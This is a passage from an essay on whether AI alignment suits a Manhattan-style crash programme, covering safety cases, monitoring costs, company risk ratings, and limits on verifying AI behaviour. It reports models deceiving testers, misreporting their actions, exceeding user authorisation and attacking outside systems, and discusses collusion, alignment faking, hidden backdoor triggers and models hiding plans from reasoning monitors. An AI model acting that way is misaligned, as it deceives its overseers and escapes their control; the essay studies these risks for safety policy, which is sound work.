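| Developers won't accept a loss of performance for safety | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
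| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The three techniques that are easiest for developers to use have nearly the same weaknesses, so combining them protects people much less than their number suggests. The other two require more resources. Scientist AI would explain and predict but never act, and iterated amplification would have a person divide each task among weaker AI systems and then train them on the results. Dung and Mai rank both among the techniques with the fewest weaknesses, but they are inconsistent about iterated amplification, which they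 also describe as prone to deception and collusion.

They are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, since at least one of the two works in every condition except the last. But in most of the other conditions, only one of them works. If models began to collude, for example, people would again be relying on a single safeguard, representation engineering. Having one safeguard against every known failure is a good start, but defence in depth requires several against each.

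Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It covers a sample of techniques, gives no probabilities, and leaves out monitoring and safety testing. Their advice about priorities is still sound. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. Adding one that independently misses 20 per cent lowers the joint failure rate to 2 per cent, while adding one that misses only 5 per cent, but always in cases the first also misses, lowers it to 5 per cent. The less reliable safeguard is the better addition because it fails for different reasons.

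Every extra safeguard takes resources, a burden researchers call a safety tax. After the July attack, OpenAI began running classifiers on a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produced, and passing suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this takes extra computing power, estimated at 20 per cent of what is used to run the monitored models. That is a substantial tax, but the company can weigh the figure against the reduction in risk. The investigators are also AI systems, so if they resemble the models they watch, they may share their blind spots.

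### Putting the argument in writing

A developer that has estimated its risks and chosen its safeguards still has to convince other people that its system is safe. Many dangerous industries use a safety case for this, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to use safety cases for the most advanced AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release. The Manhattan Project's engineers relied on a similar kind of argument when they trusted the untested uranium bomb.

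Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes such an argument from three claims. The first is that dangerous goals are unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them. The second is that an assessment before release found no coherent dangerous goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. If the third claim is false, the assessment loses most of its value, because a model that can fake the results will pass whatever its goals are. This claim also becomes harder to defend as models become more capable, so a safety case that was sound for one model can fail for its successor.

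When OpenAI called for safety documentation in September 2026, it also published guidelines for frontier training runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. For alignment, OpenAI wants developers to clean up training tasks so that cheating isn't rewarded, penalise models that exploit a task, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. For containment, it wants them to use versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes. For monitoring, it wants alerts that can pause a run automatically, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

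One rule in the guidelines addresses common causes: the automated graders that reward or punish a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they could, a model punished for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. Training meant to improve alignment would then have left a monitor that reads the reasoning unable to detect the cheating.

The guidelines also require senior leaders to approve a run. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists them as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Before the run, staff should take part in an exercise where they imagine how it could go wrong and record their dissent. After an incident, the company should look for the root cause and publish what it finds. Mowshowitz thinks full compliance would put the industry "miles ahead" of where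 it is, but he doubts it would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His doubt is reasonable, because a developer could adopt every practice on the list and still not know whether the remaining risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a sharper criticism of a scheme in which outside auditors could halt a company's work until it made a convincing case that its model was safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under strong pressure to let progress continue, and companies would end up doing dangerous work with the auditors' approval. He adds that a scheme which only blocks deployment may act too late, like a driver who first tries the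 brakes at the cliff edge, and does nothing about the theft of a company's research.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism because they apply during training. They don't address the main point, and OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. But Westover's argument gives auditors a good reason to reject weak cases. If no developer can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, an honest auditor should reject any case for one, and the scheme fails only if the auditor isn't independent enough to do so.

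### How companies describe and act on the risk

Anthropic rates the risks of its models in the system cards it publishes with them. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 remained low given its current safeguards. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, "very low" and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes this rating more fully as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

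Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April, shows how risk can rise while alignment improves. According to the blogger harshitrathod (2026), its system card described it as both the best-aligned model Anthropic had made and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high. A developer that measured only how often its models misbehaved would report progress even though the risk had risen.

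Anthropic's ratings let readers compare models, but "very low" could mean a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Over 30 years, the first adds up to a 26 per cent chance and the second to almost none. Verbal ratings are also hard to prove wrong. Anthropic later admitted that it found more severe misalignment in its cybersecurity incidents than its audits had led it to expect. If it had published a probability for such incidents beforehand, outsiders could now judge how wrong it was.

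OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a graded standard with consequences. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it at the end of September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in testing than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It did not always report its actions accurately. It also went beyond what users had authorised, continuing without asking and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

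The new model was less "lazy", though, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Users want an agent to keep trying but also to stop at the limits they set, so a single alignment score could have hidden the model's decline in respecting limits behind its gain in persistence.

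OpenAI reached this decision by comparing the new model with the old one on specific faults and finding it worse, without needing to know the probability of a catastrophe. That is a strength of graded standards, but the value of a comparison depends on its baseline. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra itself was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks. A company that only requires each model to be no worse than the last will permanently lower its standard after one bad release.

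The decision was also fairly easy. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, and Sam Altman described holding it back as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI still hopes to develop later models from the same base, so it stopped the release but not the underlying research. A model that customers loved but carried a small chance of disaster would be a harder test of the company's standards.

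In November OpenAI asked for thresholds that all leading developers would share. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) says a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold, and that the first should depend on whether it could reliably monitor their behaviour. OpenAI suggested locating the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

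perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that came next)

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports serious weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

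Perplexity is also a measure of ability, so two models could predict text equally well and differ greatly in how often they deceive their users. Perplexity could still help determine when a developer must produce evidence of safety, much as a vehicle's weight determines which driving licence one needs, but it cannot show that the evidence is good enough.

### Degrees of difficulty

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* described a range of possibilities for how hard alignment will turn out to be. At the optimistic end, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers come from elsewhere, such as misuse. In the middle, catastrophe is plausible, but a great deal of scientific and engineering work can prevent it. At the pessimistic end, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, and so must not build one. Anthropic did not claim to know which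 was true and considered finding out an important part of its work.

Evidence since then counts against the optimistic end of Anthropic's range. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that current training does not reliably prevent serious misbehaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, especially because risks now emerge while developers are still building a system. The same companies have also found faults and reduced them, so the evidence does not show that the problem is unsolvable. The middle of the range fits the evidence best, but the pessimistic end remains untested because nobody has yet built a system so much more capable than people.

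An untested possibility can dominate the total risk. Suppose someone gives the optimistic scenario a 50 per cent chance, the middle one 40 and the pessimistic one 10, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1, 2 and 50 per cent in each. These figures are invented, but the sum is instructive:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.85%

The pessimistic scenario, though the least likely, supplies 5 of those 5.85 percentage points. Halving the risk in the middle scenario would lower the total by only 0.4 points, whereas good evidence against the pessimistic scenario would bring the total below 1 per cent. Research that makes today's models behave better may therefore lower the estimate less than research into the behaviour of much more capable systems.

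### Estimating something that has never happened

The obvious objection to such calculations is that their numbers are made up. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so there is no record from which to estimate how often one would happen, and the absence of one so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people start out thinking the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After 30 years without a catastrophe, they should still give the higher figure a 43 per cent chance, because even at that level of risk, 30 years would usually pass without one. To rule out a yearly risk above 0.1 per cent from experience alone, with the customary 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Developers also replace their models every few months, so even the short record so far mostly describes systems no longer in use.

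Aviation has the same difficulty with its rarest failures. To demonstrate a rate of one in a billion hours by flying alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which is impossible before an aircraft enters service. Engineers work instead from the parts, whose failure rates they can measure, and calculate how often the fatal combination will occur. A similar calculation for AI might be

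P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(escape, given an attempt) × P(no one stops it in time, given an escape) × P(catastrophe, given that no one stops it)

Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the calculation can account for causes that several steps share. For example, if the agents that escape are also the best at hiding, the chance that nobody stops them should be higher than the monitor's ordinary failure rate.

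OpenAI's incidents provide some evidence on the first three factors, at least for current models. Companies could gather more by also counting the attempts their safeguards blocked, as Mowshowitz wants, because blocked attempts are much more common than disasters. We have no comparable evidence on the last factor, and no established theory fills the gap the way physics did before Trinity. The first three factors may also change as models become more capable, and models that recognise a test can distort the measurements.

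Many decisions don't require an accurate probability of disaster. OpenAI could tell that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor without knowing how likely either was to cause a disaster. A developer can likewise discover that two safeguards fail for the same reason, or be fairly sure that it has lowered the risk by cutting the time it takes to stop a runaway agent. A wide range of estimates may still be enough to decide whether to build something at all. If experts put the chance of disaster anywhere from 0.5 to 50 per cent, and society will tolerate no more than 0.01 per cent, they can conclude that the project should wait without agreeing on a figure.

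This reply works best as a case for stopping. Anyone approving a system that could cause a catastrophe would have to show that the risk is below the limit, and the missing evidence matters a great deal for that decision. Measurement can guide safety work on today's models and justify a halt, but it cannot yet show that a superintelligence is safe enough to run.

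## Whether alignment suits a crash programme

Concentrated research put people on the Moon, but the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s achieved much less. In 2008 the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson published "Three rules for technological fixes" in Nature to help governments predict which social problems research can solve quickly. Their rules can also test whether alignment is ready for a crash programme, and some parts of alignment meet them much better than others.

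### Why vaccines improved and reading lessons didn't

Sarewitz and Nelson compare preventing disease with teaching children to read, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Researchers have worked hard on both, but teaching reading has no technology as effective as the vaccine. There is no compelling evidence that reading lessons have become more effective, even over a century.

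Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that a technology should contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing a disease, so it works even in a health system they call "notoriously dysfunctional". How well a reading method works, by contrast, depends on the teacher, the school and the child.

The next rule is that people should be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents, insurers and manufacturers can cooperate on vaccination because they can all see what it achieves. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute, and steady improvement has resolved many objections about risk.

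The last rule is that research contributes most when it improves a standard technique that already works, which Sarewitz and Nelson call a technical core. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom more than two centuries ago. Its inventors did not have to understand why it worked, but later researchers needed a working technique to improve.

Sarewitz and Nelson say that sponsors of research on problems that fail these rules should describe it as a search for fundamental knowledge, which may succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing. They do not say that governments should refuse to fund such research.

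The rules have exceptions. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, give the example of Alessandro Volta, who invented the electric battery with no body of theory to guide him and no standard technique to improve. They conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for success, and use them to screen out unpromising technologies. In their method, experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a function combines the three scores. A zero on any rule must make the total zero, and a perfect score on one rule must leave the total to depend on the other two. Multiplying the scores is one simple way to meet these conditions:

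promise = cause × measurement × core

A technology that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three rules averages 0.63, but the product of its scores is only 0.08. When the scores are multiplied, high scores on two rules cannot make up for a very low score on the third. Volta's battery would also have scored badly, so a screen this strict will sometimes reject a technology that later succeeds.

### The bomb, the Moon and cancer

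The atomic bomb does well on causes if the problem was to build an extremely powerful weapon, because the chain reaction itself produced the explosion. Some people had a larger problem in mind. Alvin Weinberg, a longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 (Johnston, 2018). He saw the Manhattan Project as the model of such a fix because a powerful weapon had overcome enemy aggression without diplomacy (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). But the bomb does badly as a solution to war, because its design does not determine who will own one or when they will use it.

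The historian Wellerstein (2013) describes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* how the Manhattan Project's purpose changed while it was under way. The project began as a way to deter a German bomb, but its leaders came to assume, with little debate, that they would use the weapon whether or not the enemy had one, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. The engineers' task stayed the same throughout, and the Trinity test clearly showed whether they had completed it.

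The project's technical core is harder to judge. Nobody had produced a chain reaction when the government first spent money on the subject, but Fermi's team produced one on 2 December 1942, less than four weeks before Roosevelt approved the full programme. The gun design borrowed from ordinary artillery. Most of the later spending was on doing at enormous scale what scientists had already done with tiny samples. Wellerstein estimates that around 80 per cent of the money went to the sites producing uranium and plutonium, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the centre of the scientific research. Implosion was the exception, because nobody had made it work when Oppenheimer reorganised his laboratory around it, though it succeeded within a year.

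Apollo, the American programme to land astronauts on the Moon, satisfies all three rules. A rocket that can carry people to the Moon and back solves the problem of getting them there. NASA gave the programme five goals, including scientific exploration and "preeminence in space", but everyone could judge it by whether the astronauts landed and came home. Apollo also had an existing core to improve, since the United States had launched its first astronaut about three weeks before President Kennedy proposed the landing. A third of Apollo's money, $6.4 billion of $19.4 billion at the prices of the time, then went on the much larger Saturn V rockets.

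The "war on cancer", which the US government began in 1971, is a mixed case. Cancer is many diseases with different causes, so no single treatment could cure them all. Survival is a clear measure of success, but it can take years to measure. Some cancers already had a technical core in 1971. Doctors were producing long remissions in childhood leukaemia with combinations of drugs, but they had almost nothing for some other cancers.

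Supporters of the campaign against cancer wanted to run it more like a space programme. Mowery, Nelson and Martin report in *Technology policy and global warming* that Congress pressed for contracts with fixed products and deadlines, whereas the government's medical research institutes normally gave grants for open-ended science. Congress also debated whether to put the campaign under a separate authority reporting directly to the White House. Although cancer is still a major killer, Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to call the campaign a failure, given how many cancers are now treatable and how much researchers have learned.

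Alignment, like cancer, covers many problems with different causes. Anyone who promises that one programme will solve them all will probably disappoint people, even if the programme solves several.

### Why money was not enough for energy

The Congressional Research Service compared the costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the cost of federal energy research, all in 2008 dollars.

| Programme | Total cost | Average per year | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of GDP in peak year |
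|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 only | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost almost as much as the other two programmes combined, and for six years it received as much per year as Apollo. Although it took up a smaller share of a larger economy, a shortage of money cannot fully explain why it achieved less.

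One part of it deliberately imitated the earlier triumphs. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects making substitutes for oil. Senator J. Bennett Johnston predicted that historians would rank its achievements with the Manhattan Project and Apollo (Yang and Oppenheimer, 2007, *A “Manhattan Project” for climate change?*). Then oil prices fell, private buyers lost interest, and the government closed the programme in 1986. South Africa did establish a synthetic fuel industry, but its government controlled the fuel market and bought most of the output.

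Yang and Oppenheimer draw on this history to reject a Manhattan Project for climate change. The wartime government was the only customer, and it paid its contractors' costs in full, added a fee, and took the product at whatever price resulted. Clean energy has to win over private buyers, who will compare it with what they already use. If a government pays only for the invention, which economists call technology push, nobody may adopt it.

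Yang and Oppenheimer distinguish two market failures. Companies invest too little in research because others can copy the results, and public money partly corrects this. Companies also have little reason to install cleaner equipment while they can pollute for free, and research funding doesn't change that. They consider the second failure far more serious. They want rules that limit emissions without dictating the technology, so that companies have a reason to invent and buy whatever works. They also support more energy research, but they reject the idea that research could come first and regulation later.

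Mowery and colleagues add that the customers for clean energy range from power stations to dairy farms and are spread across the world. Early versions of a new technology are usually expensive and unreliable, and improve through years of use. A single breakthrough delivered to a single buyer is therefore the wrong model. The economist Jeffrey Sachs (2015) was more sympathetic to the analogy and endorsed a Global Apollo Programme for clean energy, arguing that public money can steer technology in a chosen direction. His view is compatible with much of what the critics say, since they also want public research, but steering an invention is easier than getting millions of people to buy it.

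An alignment method would need far fewer adopters than clean energy does. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and if they all adopted a good method, most of the people who use those models would benefit without having to choose it. Companies that publish their models weaken this advantage, because anyone with a copy can retrain it. Even so, adopting the method would take few decisions compared with replacing the world's boilers, cars and power stations.

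The companies would still need a reason to adopt the method. They will gladly pay to stop a model from inventing facts, because customers notice. They have less reason to pay for a safeguard against an AI takeover, which may slow the product down and mostly benefits people outside the company. This is the same market failure that occurs when companies can pollute for free. OpenAI accepted a large computing bill for extra monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but a company that has had no such incident may be less willing. Hammond's plan would partly solve this by confining the riskiest training to government data centres, where the government could require the safeguards, much as it once ordered the building of the bomb.

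### Three alignment tasks

Under another test, which Mowery and colleagues quote from a study of vaccine research, running research as a centralised mission is appropriate only when the way forward is fairly clear and the development work is inherently large. Alignment tasks vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Task | Does the method act on the cause? | Can people agree on what counts as success? | Is there a working technique to improve? |
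|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing one measured failure | Partly | Yes, on the chosen tests | Yes |
| Interpreting a model's internal workings | Only if someone acts on the findings | Sometimes | Partly |
| Securing good behaviour from superintelligence | Nobody knows | No | Not yet |

Sycophancy is one of the ten faults in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Standard tests measure it, and further training on well-chosen examples reduces it. Researchers can try a new version of this technique in half an hour, which makes it a better technical core for a crash programme than the builders of the bomb had in 1942. But the training may stop a model from flattering people only in the situations the tests cover, without removing whatever made it flatter them.

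Still, money and staff can speed up this work without a Manhattan Project. The automated researchers are cheap to run, and work on sycophancy does not have to wait for progress on deception. A programme could take on hundreds of faults at once, but it would be a collection of small projects that a company or a university could run separately. It would have nothing like the uranium plants to justify putting one person in charge.

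Interpreting a model's internal workings comes closer to needing the scale of a crash programme, because it takes the large models and computing power that Hammond wanted the government to supply, but the way forward is less clear. Interpretation is more like a medical scan than a vaccine, because it may reveal a dangerous goal but somebody still has to remove it. A reliable scan would still be extremely valuable, because it could distinguish a system with good goals from one that behaves well only until it has a chance to pursue other goals, which tests of behaviour cannot do.

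Researchers can measure how well they detect hidden goals when they plant the goals themselves. They can train ten models to have a hidden goal, mix them with ten ordinary ones, and count how many a second team identifies. With a model that nobody has tampered with, they have no known answer to check against, so if the second team finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the team may have missed something. The underlying techniques are also incomplete. OpenAI already runs classifiers on its models' internal activity to flag suspicious cases, and engineers can steadily improve them. But flagging a suspicious case falls far short of identifying the model's goals.

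Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, as an alternative to the Manhattan Project. It arguably had few tangible results itself, but it gave other scientists tools and methods they could use for decades. Interpretability research could reasonably aim to provide similar tools and methods. But the genome had a known length, so researchers could tell how much remained to be read, while nobody can yet tell how much of a language model remains to be understood.

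Getting a superintelligence to behave well is the part of alignment least suited to a crash programme. Nobody knows which features of training would produce good behaviour in a system that far surpasses people, and tests on weaker systems may not reveal that such a system would behave badly. Researchers also have no superintelligence on which to develop techniques.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found the same combination in solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. His *Why I Support a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering Technologies*, published by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, argues that the technology fails all three of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. Scientists cannot fully predict its effects. If a severe cold spell followed, they would disagree about whether the project had caused it. They also have no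 "practice planet Earth" on which to improve the method. Supporters told Pielke that a ban on experiments would prevent anyone from ever finding out whether geoengineering works. He agrees but still wants the ban, because the experiment would put everyone at risk. MIRI's argument about the first critical attempt has the same structure.

Unlike climate engineers, AI developers have a series of weaker systems to practise on. If Leike and Garriga-Alonso are right that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last, the methods that work on one can serve as the technical core for the next, and the task will become more like improving a vaccine. But if MIRI is right that the decisive system will differ from everything before it, the score for a technical core will stay close to zero, and good scores elsewhere won't make up for it. The rules cannot settle that dispute, but they show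 that it is the most important one for anyone proposing a crash programme for superintelligence.

### Several routes at once

A defender of the analogy can reply that this asks too much. The bomb's builders did not know which way of producing fissile material would work either, so they tried several. *A New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy Independence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Don Gillespie, a young engineer at wartime Los Alamos, who remembered "trying all possible approaches simultaneously, without regard to cost". On this reading, the lesson of the Manhattan Project is to fund varied research while nobody knows what will succeed. Almudi and colleagues use the Sarewitz and Nelson rules in a similar way, discarding the poor routes and recommending parallel work on the rest.

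The arithmetic favours this. The formula for yearly risks, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of n independent routes succeeds when each has a probability p. Four routes with a 30 per cent chance each give a 76 per cent chance of at least one success, and eight give 94 per cent. But the routes may all rest on a shared assumption. If that assumption has a probability q of being true, and every route fails when it is false, the chance becomes

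q × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

If q, the chance that the assumption is true, is 50 per cent, four routes give a 38 per cent chance of success and eight give 47 per cent. No number of routes can raise the chance of success above 50 per cent, so at that point the sponsor should spend money on finding out whether the assumption is true.

The Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb all assumed that a fission weapon was physically possible, and the physicists had strong grounds to believe this before the expensive construction began. Many alignment methods assume that what works on today's models will work on much stronger ones. The evidence for that is weaker, so a good portfolio would include research that tests the assumption and some methods that don't depend on it.

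The wartime methods were also all supposed to produce material for a bomb. Some might fail, but the plants could process one another's output, and an engineer could weigh the material and check its purity. Alignment researchers often cannot compare their results this way. A team that makes a model more truthful and a team that finds a way to limit its access to the internet have both made progress, but there is no common unit for deciding which should get next year's budget. The portfolio reply therefore works best for a narrow goal, such as preventing AI systems from seizing power, and gets weaker as the goal expands towards serving everyone's values.

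A crash programme would also have to choose which methods to pursue. Groves could order a method dropped or expanded, but Mowery and colleagues recommend dividing such decisions among several funders when the best path is uncertain. Several government agencies funded early American computing research, with no single one in charge, which let engineers explore many designs. British medical research benefited from a government research council, the health service, charities and drug companies all paying for work they considered promising. Attempts to coordinate or merge the public funders mostly failed, which Mowery and colleagues count among the reasons for the field's success. When several funders back different ideas, one director's mistake is less likely to close the route that would have worked.

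This suggests a mixed arrangement for alignment. A few large facilities could supply the chips and models that most researchers lack, as Hammond proposed, while many funders with different opinions decided what to study with them. This would be more like a shared telescope than Los Alamos. It would resemble the Manhattan Project mainly in the size of its budget, though it would also share the project's willingness to try several approaches. It would not have a single commander or a single design.

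The wartime history supports the defender better on timing, because the project stayed small until a bomb looked feasible. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 followed a similar course. According to the Institute for Progress, researchers who mostly had other diseases in mind made many of the core discoveries years before the pandemic, and the emergency helped turn them into a product at scale. Superintelligence alignment looks more like the bomb in 1939 than in 1942. A sponsor could fund a wide range of exploratory research now and prepare to expand quickly if one line began to work, which Byrd's proposal for a small initial team would allow.

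People who expect superintelligence within a few years may think this is too slow, and they can point out that a programme with poor odds may still be worth its cost. Suppose a project as expensive as the wartime one had only a 1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill all eight billion people. It would save 80 million lives on average, at about $275 each. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules don't count against spending the money, provided the sponsor is honest about the odds. Otherwise, governments and companies might believe the programme would probably succeed and keep building superintelligence, expecting the solution to be ready in time.

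## Whether anyone could tell that alignment had been achieved

The people running a crash programme need a way to tell when they have succeeded. The engineers at Trinity knew within seconds, because the nuclear explosion was itself the result they wanted. An aligned superintelligence would have to behave acceptably in every situation it meets, including ones nobody has imagined, and no single event could show that it will.

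### What one test can show

The designers of the implosion bomb claimed that their device could explode, and one explosion was enough to prove it. Even a million successes cannot prove that an AI system will never do something terrible, though one failure would disprove it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar contrast between mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, and alignment research, which has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do. If a model scores 99.9 per cent on a safety test, the 0.1 per cent of cases that went wrong are the informative ones.

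Engineers make reliable claims about situations they have never tested. Before a bridge opens, they test it with a few loads and use the theory of structures to work out how the bridge would respond to others. Similarly, the Trinity test was informative about the Nagasaki bomb because the same physics applied in New Mexico and Japan.

Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Suppose a malicious developer trains a model to behave well unless a prompt contains a certain forty-digit number. A tester who didn't know the number could guess a billion times a second for the age of the universe and almost certainly not find it. Faults that arise by accident are rarely hidden so well, but the tester has no general way of knowing how hard they are to find.

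### Why no general method can exist

Großmann's second claim is that even if people agree on a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose system will meet it. He bases part of his argument on the theory of computation.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it would ever delete your files. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P that leaves your files alone ever finishes, because it could check a new program that runs P and then deletes the files if P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none has. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to safety.

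Many neural networks avoid this problem because they always finish after a fixed number of steps. Someone could in principle check every input, but a network with just 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2^300 possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Großmann cites a proof by Ayushi Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all the inputs of a simple feed-forward network is NP-hard. Computer scientists know no fast method that solves every problem of this kind, and most doubt that one exists. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs, and the forty-digit number is an extreme example of this.

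Instead of checking the system beforehand, a developer could watch what it does. But Großmann cites a further proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no method can always determine whether an action will cause harm. He also gives an example of harm that a monitor could easily miss. A model that must not attack software is writing a secure chat program when it finds a previously unknown flaw in a popular encryption library. It avoids the flaw with an odd workaround, which obeys the rule, but anyone who studies the workaround may discover the flaw.

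Developers also cannot be sure of training in the right behaviour from the start, because they have to train on a stand-in for what they want, such as people's ratings. Großmann cites an experiment in which optimising harder for the stand-in at first improved performance on a more trustworthy measure and then made it worse.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. He thinks assigning a second AI to supervise the first doesn't solve this, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI in need of auditing. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a narrow system that no longer changes what it does.

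### Systems that people design to be checked

These worst-case results rule out a single method that works for every system, but not guarantees for restricted systems. A programmer can easily prove that a particular ten-line program never pays out more than £100, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this because she only has to understand that program. Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable, but thinks anyone who promises a general guarantee should be held to the worst case. That standard is reasonable, but it is a reason to promise less, and people can still build something useful with a narrower guarantee.

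*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) suggests that developers start with a few components that have the property they want and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so that every system they build has it too. These systems would run more slowly and might be less accurate. The main practical difficulty would be writing the function that determines whether an output is acceptable, which raises the problem of choosing a target again.

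Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a check covers one fixed system, not whatever that system turns itself into. But an agent could be free to rewrite itself while all its payments pass through a filter that blocks anything over £100. The limit would hold for every later version, provided the agent could not alter the filter or move money another way. He would say the designer has given up some generality to get this guarantee, which is true, but a bank might consider the guarantee worth the loss.

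*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes much further than either of them. It offers five mathematical arguments, claims that each alone shows that alignment is impossible, even with a small margin for error, and calls the whole case "airtight". Results about how hard it is to check a system cannot support a conclusion that broad, because a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it, and a developer can choose to build one that is easier to check.

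The most ambitious constructive proposal is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and others put forward in 2024. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that uses both to calculate a limit on the risk. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. This is less of a problem for an AI system that only operates the valves in a chemical plant, because engineers can model the plant fairly well and might get a useful guarantee. Nobody can write a comparable model of everything that could follow when a system negotiates contracts, writes software and talks to millions of people. A guarantee is hardest to get for the general-purpose superintelligence that a crash programme would be trying to align.

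### When a model recognises the test

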